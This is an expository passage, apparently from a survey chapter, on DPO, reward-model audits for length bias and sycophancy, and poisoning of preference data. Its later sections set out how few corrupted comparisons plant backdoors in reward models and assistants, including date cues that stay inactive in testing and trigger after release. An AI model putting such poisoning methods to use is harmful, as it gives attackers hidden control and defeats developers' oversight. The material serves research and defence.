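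Other work qualifies the finding that a single pair is enough to cause displacement. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update from one pair also affects similar replies in other pairs, and this interference may add to displacement in large datasets. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats similar replies as a likely cause, and proposes a method to use alongside existing ones for pairs whose replies differ little. The basic result therefore still holds for standard DPO and SimPO, while the modified losses reduce displacement in their developers' tests. Those tests mostly concern helpfulness and summarising, so they are weaker evidence about refusals.

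### Models that still rank pairs wrongly

DPO can also raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other without making it the more likely of the two. Suppose an assistant gives the Zuma reply 90% of the time and the Ramaphosa reply 10%, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. At λ = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, but the assistant still gives the wrong answer four times as often as the right one.

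*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four models scored 53–54% with an adjustment for length and 40–42% without it. The unadjusted figures are below chance partly because people often prefer longer replies, and each extra token lowers a reply's probability.

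Perfect training would not always reach 100% either. If a share α of raters prefer $y_w$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If 73% of raters prefer the Ramaphosa reply, perfect training at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the model giving it rather than the Zuma reply by 2.7, which is too little to overcome a starting ratio of 9 to 1 in favor of the Zuma reply. At λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 20,000. Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve for each model over a range of λ, and found that actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median of those values.

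Part of the reason is that starting policies often rank pairs wrongly by a huge margin. If the preferred reply is 25 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of about 14%, the rejected reply starts out $e^{50}$ times as likely. At λ = 0.1, the loss on that pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007 before the ranking changed. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the held-out loss was lowest.

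Low ranking accuracy does not prove that an assistant is bad, because users see the replies it writes, not how it ranks two existing ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose with the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to another, but later it kept rising while the win rate fell. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did no better, so the low scores aren't specific to DPO.

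### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL penalty, λ, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, win rates rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

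The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and larger models over-optimised less. IPO was the most resistant of the three methods. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so training on a single rater's choice can widen the gap without limit. At λ = 0.1, predicting that choice with 99% confidence requires training to multiply the preferred reply's odds by about $10^{20}$. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises if the gap grows further.

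The loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate among models of the same size, so an engineer could not have used them to find the best point to stop training. Correcting for length changed when quality declined but did not solve the problem. These experiments use GPT-4 in place of the true reward, so any biases it has affect the curves.

### Compared with RLHF

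Developers who skip the reward model don't have to train it, generate and score new replies throughout training, or run a reinforcement-learning stage that is hard to tune. But DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model and on the same comparisons, so misled raters, disagreements between raters that are pooled together, and deliberately corrupted labels remain a problem.

Removing the reward model also removes a source of feedback. If an assistant in RLHF began answering "Mandela", the reward model would score that reply. A low score would reverse the drift, while a mistaken high score would reinforce it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it gives no feedback on replies outside that set. RLHF therefore depends more on how accurately the reward model scores new replies, and DPO on how well the dataset covers them.

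Rafailov and colleagues originally tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found it better than RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Chen and colleagues cite several later studies in which methods that train on the policy's own new replies did better than DPO. Engineers can also repeat DPO in rounds, each time using new comparisons of the latest policy's replies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several findings that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few replies to such questions are correct, so if training lowers the probability of a correct reply, a wrong one will probably become more likely.

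Training a model on its own replies does not by itself prevent displacement. Displacement occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models being trained had written both replies in every pair, and the replies were often too similar. DPO did not cause displacement when Razin and colleagues used human-labelled replies from a varied set of other models.

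## Audits of reward models and preference data

An audit tests a finished reward model or dataset for particular defects without training a policy. Most auditors change one feature of a reply, keep everything else the same, and measure how the score changes. For example, an auditor might add "I'm not entirely sure, but" to a correct answer. If its score then falls below that of a confident wrong answer, the model is rewarding confidence over accuracy. Other auditors search for the replies that a reward model scores highest and look at what they have in common. To audit a dataset, researchers label the features of both replies in each comparison and check which features predict the raters' choices.

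### How accurate a reward model can be

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the reply that a rater preferred. Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100%, because raters disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefer the more popular of two replies. Two raters picked at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and a reward model that favours the popular reply matches a random rater with probability $q$.

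The rate of agreement gives only a range for the best achievable accuracy. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If raters in general split 84 to 16 on every pair, the best achievable accuracy is 84%. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it is 73%. In general, when two raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs (at least half), the best achievable accuracy lies between $a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big)$.

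A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters agree on the same data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) cites an accuracy of about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. If raters agreed on 73% of those pairs, the model could be close to the highest achievable accuracy or 12 points below it. Accuracy also does not show whether the model relies on a superficial feature such as length.

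### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied how response length affects each stage of RLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model. In the WebGPT dataset, people compared long answers to questions. Stack uses upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as preferences. For RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one better than the other.

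| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer reply | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score, for replies to the same question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in learned reward among replies of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

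The WebGPT raters preferred the longer reply only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues trace this to training, throughout which the reward models gave both replies similar scores in most comparisons. When a model was confident, it usually favoured the longer reply, even when raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so the reward models learned to rely on it more heavily than the raters did.

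They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting policies with the starting policy. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%.

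The judges may have favoured long replies, but that does not fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight drafts from the starting policy, the WebGPT replies were longer than the length-only policy's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to add descriptive detail to reach the target length. Length may therefore have been a useful proxy in these experiments, but the learned rewards added almost nothing to it on this measure.

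### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose reward was a weighted sum of these features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

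With the other features held equal, each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies, a preference that conflicts with the one for agreement when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They made a second version by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling produced less truthful replies with the original than with the second version. The original model could evidently detect more truthful replies, but it did not always give them the highest score.

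However, agreeing with users is often correct, and a later audit took this into account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how much each reply agreed with it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The model's judgments matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. In the table below, a gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

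| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The datasets differ in who judged the replies. HH-RLHF used paid crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena collected votes from people who had written the requests themselves. Its large gap on invalid moral claims may mean that people are less willing to be corrected about their own conduct than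 about someone else's.

A weak preference in the data can still matter. Excluding ties, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 59% of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. Length was about as predictive in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, where reward models came to rely on it heavily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general, even if every rater had a good reason to agree.

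### Biases in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

One test for length bias compared each reward model's scores for three answers to the same school mathematics problem: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model favoured the long correct answer, as earlier work would suggest. Several of the newer models favoured the short one, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently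 overcorrected.

All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. They usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When only the correct answer began with a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model also favoured some positions in a list of options over others.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the model scored the suggested answer highest.

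| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Wrong suggestions should never have changed the result, but they did in about a quarter of cases even for the best model. The DeBERTa model, in the last row, had answered all of its questions correctly without help, yet it chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Some of its errors may therefore come from sensitivity to any extra text and have little to do with the user's opinion.

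Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the text as a vector $h$. They averaged this vector over replies with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average over replies without it. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction $p$, and the correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

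$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction reduced the biases about length and doubt, and for some models the bias about position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than 1 point. The correction did not work for sycophancy, because any version strong enough to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. The reward models apparently represent "the user said this" and "this is right" in overlapping ways.

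In the same audit, the scores from all five reward models correlated with how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues class this bias, like sycophancy, as one that a simple correction cannot remove.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model keeps some tendencies of the language model it is built on, even after training on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer. This guarantees finding the highest-scoring one-token answer, which sampling replies would not. In earlier work with the same method, a reward model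 built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such questions. They used word lists from psychology to identify words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing, so word frequency alone does not explain the rankings.

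The difference was already present in the base models' own probabilities. To compare two base models, Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn one into the other, using the same log-ratio of probabilities as DPO's implicit reward. Rare tokens can have huge ratios, so they weighted each token by its average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

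To see how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, they trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In other runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, but even that did not close the gap between these models and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Another pair of reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, still differed strikingly. That pair's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

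Assistants normally give answers much longer than one word, and Christian and colleagues cite only preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to longer answers. Still, the experiments with identical data show that a reward model's preferences about love and freedom can come from a source other than the raters. Ordinary comparisons probably contain little evidence about such questions, so the base model's tendencies remain.

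### Labels from AI raters

Many developers now use a language model to judge replies, often with a written constitution that describes how an assistant should behave. The judge may not apply the constitution faithfully. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. Three language models ranked candidate replies, guided by the constitution, and scored each reply on the criteria. Gaebler and colleagues then worked out how much weight each criterion had in each model's rankings.

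To score sycophancy, the grader compared a reply with new replies to the same request without the user's opinion. If the substance differed, it marked the original reply as sycophantic. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it had a positive weight in the rankings by Gemma 3 12B. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. The problem therefore depends on the judge and is not inevitable with AI labels. Each model also scored the criteria itself, so errors in recognising sycophancy could have distorted these weights.

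A judge's instructions can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that were especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values, and used each version to train Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

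### What benchmark scores predict

An audit tests for one defect at a time, while a benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy over a range of tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good reply out of four highest, so guessing scores 25%. Where possible, the researchers checked the replies against facts or rules instead of asking which one people liked. This avoids the limit imposed by disagreement between raters, but leaves out much of what people care about in a reply.

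Questions with several correct answers can test whether a reward model favours some correct answers too strongly over others, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. For example, red and green are both correct answers when an assistant is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores both above any wrong answer, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than between red and green. Otherwise, training would push the assistant towards one correct colour over another more strongly than towards correct answers over wrong ones.

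The best reward model in the original paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts practical results by having each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 drafts on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of these tests.

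Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same as the DPO model. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy did much worse, and some of those with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Results also suffered when the questions used to train the reward model did not match those used to train the policy.

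Best-of-n sampling resembles the benchmark because in both cases the reward model ranks a few finished replies. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy moves towards replies that the benchmark may not contain. Malik and colleagues also cite Razin and colleagues' finding that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training. A reward model could rank all replies correctly but score them almost equally, and the policy would then learn slowly.

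A reward model's benchmark score is also a weak predictor of how well the resulting policy will suit individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies they produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both correlations were higher than those of the two older personalised benchmarks it tested.

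### From a biased score to a biased policy

A bias in a reward model may not appear in a policy trained with it. If a reward model adds 5 points for flattery but the policy's replies to a question all flatter the user equally, the bonus has no effect, because only differences between the replies' scores affect training. If flattering replies are also less accurate, a penalty for inaccuracy may outweigh the bonus. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies more strongly against the Claude 2 reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Fein and colleagues did not test whether the biases they found carry over to policies, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies on the reward models whose values they compared.

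Other experiments show that reward models can pass their biases on to policies. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with reward models that tended to score longer replies higher, and the policies wrote much longer replies. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that policies were less biased towards style when their reward models were better at putting substance before style. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour jobs that matched gender stereotypes. They trained standard reward models on these labels, used them to select replies, and fine-tuned policies on those replies. The policies recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

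Auditors can also miss a bias because they don't know what to look for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which teams examined a language model for the effects of 52 hidden reward-model biases. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. Auditors can rely less on guesswork if they search for the highest-scoring replies, but an exhaustive search is practical only for very short ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 possible one-token replies and 10 billion two-token replies.

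## Experiments with deliberately corrupted feedback

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a system learns. A poisoner of preference data might be a paid rater, a user of the finished assistant, or someone who publishes a dataset for others to train on. Unlike raters who misreport their preferences to get an assistant that suits them, a poisoner may want something that nearly everyone else would reject, such as help with violent crime. In experiments, very small amounts of false comparison data have reversed a reward model's rankings, but the effect on the assistant itself has varied much more.

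### What an attacker can change

Some attackers can change only the labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such attackers could sign up as raters, bribe existing ones, or infect users' devices with malware that submits false choices. Raters who also write the prompts, as those for HH-RLHF did, can choose the topics of the comparisons. Anyone who supplies complete comparisons can write the replies too.

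In experiments with simulated robots, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that attackers who did not know the reward model's architecture were about as successful as those who knew it, so keeping the architecture secret offers little protection.

Some attackers may want to raise or lower the score of one outcome, or to make the whole system less accurate. Others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue the attacker chose. Backdoors are hard to find because a developer's ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the cue.

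### Flipping labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested label flips on data from three domains: control of simulated robots and Atari games, product recommendations, and the safety of chatbot answers. They chose the hardest targets, trying to promote the outcome that a reward model trained on clean labels scored lowest and to demote the one it scored highest. The table shows the promotion results for the best attack they tried.

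| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker (robot arm and two-legged robot) | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Chatbot safety | 0.3% | 100% |

The chatbot dataset had about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to repetition in the data. The same replies appeared in many comparisons, so flipping a few dozen well-chosen labels could change much of the evidence about one reply. A more varied dataset might be harder to attack. The experiment was also run only once.

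In the robot experiments, flipping the same number of labels at random had little effect, which fits the earlier finding that reward models tolerate random noise. The targeted flips also hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed them. On the Amazon data, a simple linear reward model was about as accurate as a neural network (91.5% against 92.3%), but the attacker needed twice as many flips to reach 100% success against it.

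### From the reward model to the assistant

The success rates above describe what a corrupted reward model prefers. To change an assistant, an attacker also needs the corruption to persist through reinforcement learning. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that this is much harder than corrupting the reward model.

In one experiment, a simulated rater added a secret cue to harmful requests and then marked the more harmful reply as better. The next table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the harmless reply the higher score.

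| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, the attacker could make the reward model favour harmful replies more often than not. At 5%, the cue almost exactly reversed the reward model's preferences. The attacker probably needed so few comparisons because the clean data never contained the cue, so the attacker supplied all the evidence about what it meant.

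Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor appeared in the assistants only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, roughly ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. Poisoning 3% was enough if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice or the attacker targeted a single topic, but the resulting backdoors were weaker or narrower.

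During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer chooses between replies. The assistant must produce harmful replies itself before the reward model can reinforce them, and the cue appears only in the attacker's prompts. When the assistant did learn the backdoor, it worked on harmful requests about topics the attacker had never used. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, which trains a model to imitate the preferred replies, did not produce such a general backdoor.

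Rando and Tramèr think corrupting 5% of the feedback is probably impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also made the attack easier by using the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning, and by leaving the labels unchecked. But they had to use an existing dataset, so the simulated attacker could not choose prompts suited to the target model.

An attacker who writes some of the replies in the preference data can make a reward model favour a particular kind of content. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added comparisons in which a planted reply that mentioned a chosen subject with a chosen sentiment was marked as better than the reply raters had originally rejected. Reward models trained on this data also scored planted replies above the replies raters had originally preferred, although the data contained no comparisons between the two.

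### Poisoning DPO

The effect of poisoned preferences on DPO depends heavily on the model and on the planted behaviour, although DPO might seem easier to poison because it trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons so that the preferred reply mentioned a particular company or political subject whenever a cue was present. Averaged over four subjects, the cue raised the share of replies that mentioned the subject by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Vulnerability did not consistently fall with size. Llama 2 was much less vulnerable with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but the larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly more vulnerable than the smaller ones. Without the cue, most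 models mentioned the subject about as often as clean models did.

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, they fitted the equation

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of replies that mention Tesla and $r$ is the share of poisoned comparisons. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. But the equation gives a mention rate of only 0.25% at a dose of 1%, rising to 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so for this model small doses did very little. The formula is also only a rough guide. It would exceed 100% at a slightly higher dose, and the corresponding equation for Qwen-1.5-14B gives 6% at a dose of 3%, where the main experiment found about 65%.

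A second attack used 5% of UltraFeedback and reversed comparisons on one quality at a time. When the cue was present, an automatic scorer's helpfulness ratings fell by 21 to 58 points, while its honesty ratings fell by less than 12.

Changing the training loss made only a modest difference. Fu and colleagues compared five losses on Llama-2-7B. The attack's average effect was 23 points with IPO and 28 to 30 points with the other four, including DPO. They suggest that IPO did better partly because it overfits less than DPO. However, the IPO model's behaviour without the cue changed more than any other model's. rDPO, another of the five, was designed to handle noisy labels but gave almost no protection, perhaps because deliberate errors all point in the same direction.

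In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between learning a preference and acting on it. They used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerned it.

| Model | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before and after DPO | New replies with the planted view, before and after DPO |
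|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models learned to rank nearly all the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted, but usually did not express the planted view in their own replies. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two replies in a pair. When they used supervised fine-tuning to plant other behaviours, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%, the behaviour appeared in 82–100% of test cases.

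They ran each experiment once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The result also does not mean DPO is safe, given what Fu and colleagues achieved with a smaller dose of corrupted data. It may be easier to make a model insert a name after a fixed cue than to make it take a consistent view on a whole subject.

### Cues that generalise

A developer who discovers a fixed cue can search for it and filter it out, but this is harder if the model responds to a whole class of cues. Fu and colleagues put a date in every prompt and poisoned only the comparisons with the two latest years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the poisoned years. It was 28 and 32 for two later years that were not in the training data. The model had learned to respond to something like "after a certain date", so a backdoor could stay inactive throughout testing and activate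 after release.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make an assistant give harmful replies when an angry user asks for help with violence. When they poisoned 1% of the comparisons with a varied set of angry messages, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 72% of violent requests that came with new angry messages. When they poisoned 10%, the rate was 86%.

Only part of this is due to the generalising cue. Models poisoned with an unrelated fixed cue gave harmful replies to 48% of the same requests at the lower dose and 51% at the higher one, so the generalising cue added about 24 and 34 points respectively. The attack also worked with RLHF, though slightly less well than with DPO. For Gemma-2B at a dose of 1%, the rate was 57% with RLHF and 62% with DPO.

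### How many labels an attacker needs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a minimum number of flips for a simplified form of DPO, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each reply's probability. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular policy. At that policy, the clean data still push the parameters away with a force $g$, the gradient of the clean loss. Each flipped label adds a fixed push of at most 2λ, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the flips together have to cancel $g$. The attacker therefore needs at least

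$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\lambda}$$

flips. With λ = 0.1 and a force of 20, that is 100 labels. Ten times as much data of the same kind would push about ten times as hard and raise the minimum to about 1,000.

This supports measuring doses as shares of the data, at least for this kind of attack. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, too, the attack worked less well when the assistant trained twice on data with a 3% dose than when it trained once on data with a 5% dose, even though training twice exposed it to more poisoned prompts in total. But the formula gives only a minimum, and if an attacker can only flip existing comparisons, there may be no set of flips that leads to the desired policy.

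### Votes from ordinary users

Many chat services let users vote replies up or down, and a developer who trains on those votes gives every user some influence over the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes on the model's own replies. They planted false facts, made the model more likely to write insecure code, and introduced invented financial news.

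Here, preference training changed what the model stated as fact, although developers often think of it as a way to adjust a model's tone or manners. The risk in a real service would depend on how its developer selects and weights votes. There might be no honest votes to counter a false claim about an obscure company, whereas there would be many for a famous one.

### Misleading an observer of behaviour

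IRL has no labels to flip, but people or machines that know someone will try to infer their reward can choose actions that hide it. Researchers call this problem inverse-inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose a firm gains 1 more from an order with supplier A than from one with supplier B, and a rival infers its preferences with a Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the firm splits its orders evenly, the rival will conclude that it is indifferent, and the firm will lose an average of 0.5 per order. To convince the rival that B is better by 1, the firm has to place 73% of its orders with B and lose an average of 0.73 per order. If A were better by 100, the same disguises would lose the firm 50 and 73 per order. A firm therefore loses more by hiding a stronger preference, and an observer has more reason to trust choices that would have required a large loss to fake. This protects the rival less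 if the firm knows which orders the rival can see, because it then has to pretend only on those.

An attacker can also add false demonstrations to a dataset. Suppose 73 of 100 recorded drivers turn left at a busy junction and 27 turn right. With β = 1, the inferred reward for turning left is 1 higher than for turning right. Ten false recordings of right turns would reduce the difference to 0.7. At a quiet junction with only two recorded left turns and one right turn, the same ten recordings would make turning right seem better by 1.7. A tiny share of false demonstrations in the whole dataset can therefore do large damage in situations with few genuine recordings.

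### Defences

Defences developed for other kinds of machine learning have had limited success against poisoned preferences. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried four: two that detect anomalous data, one that removes the comparisons a model fits worst, and one that randomises labels to limit each label's influence. Randomising labels worked best. On the Amazon data with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. On the chatbot data, only three of the defences were practical to run, and none had a significant effect.

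Dutta and colleagues tested six defences on a model with 1 billion parameters and a 10% dose. The strongest, which merges the suspect model's parameters with those of another model, reduced harmful replies to new angry messages from 76% to 53%. The other five left the rate between 70% and 75%.

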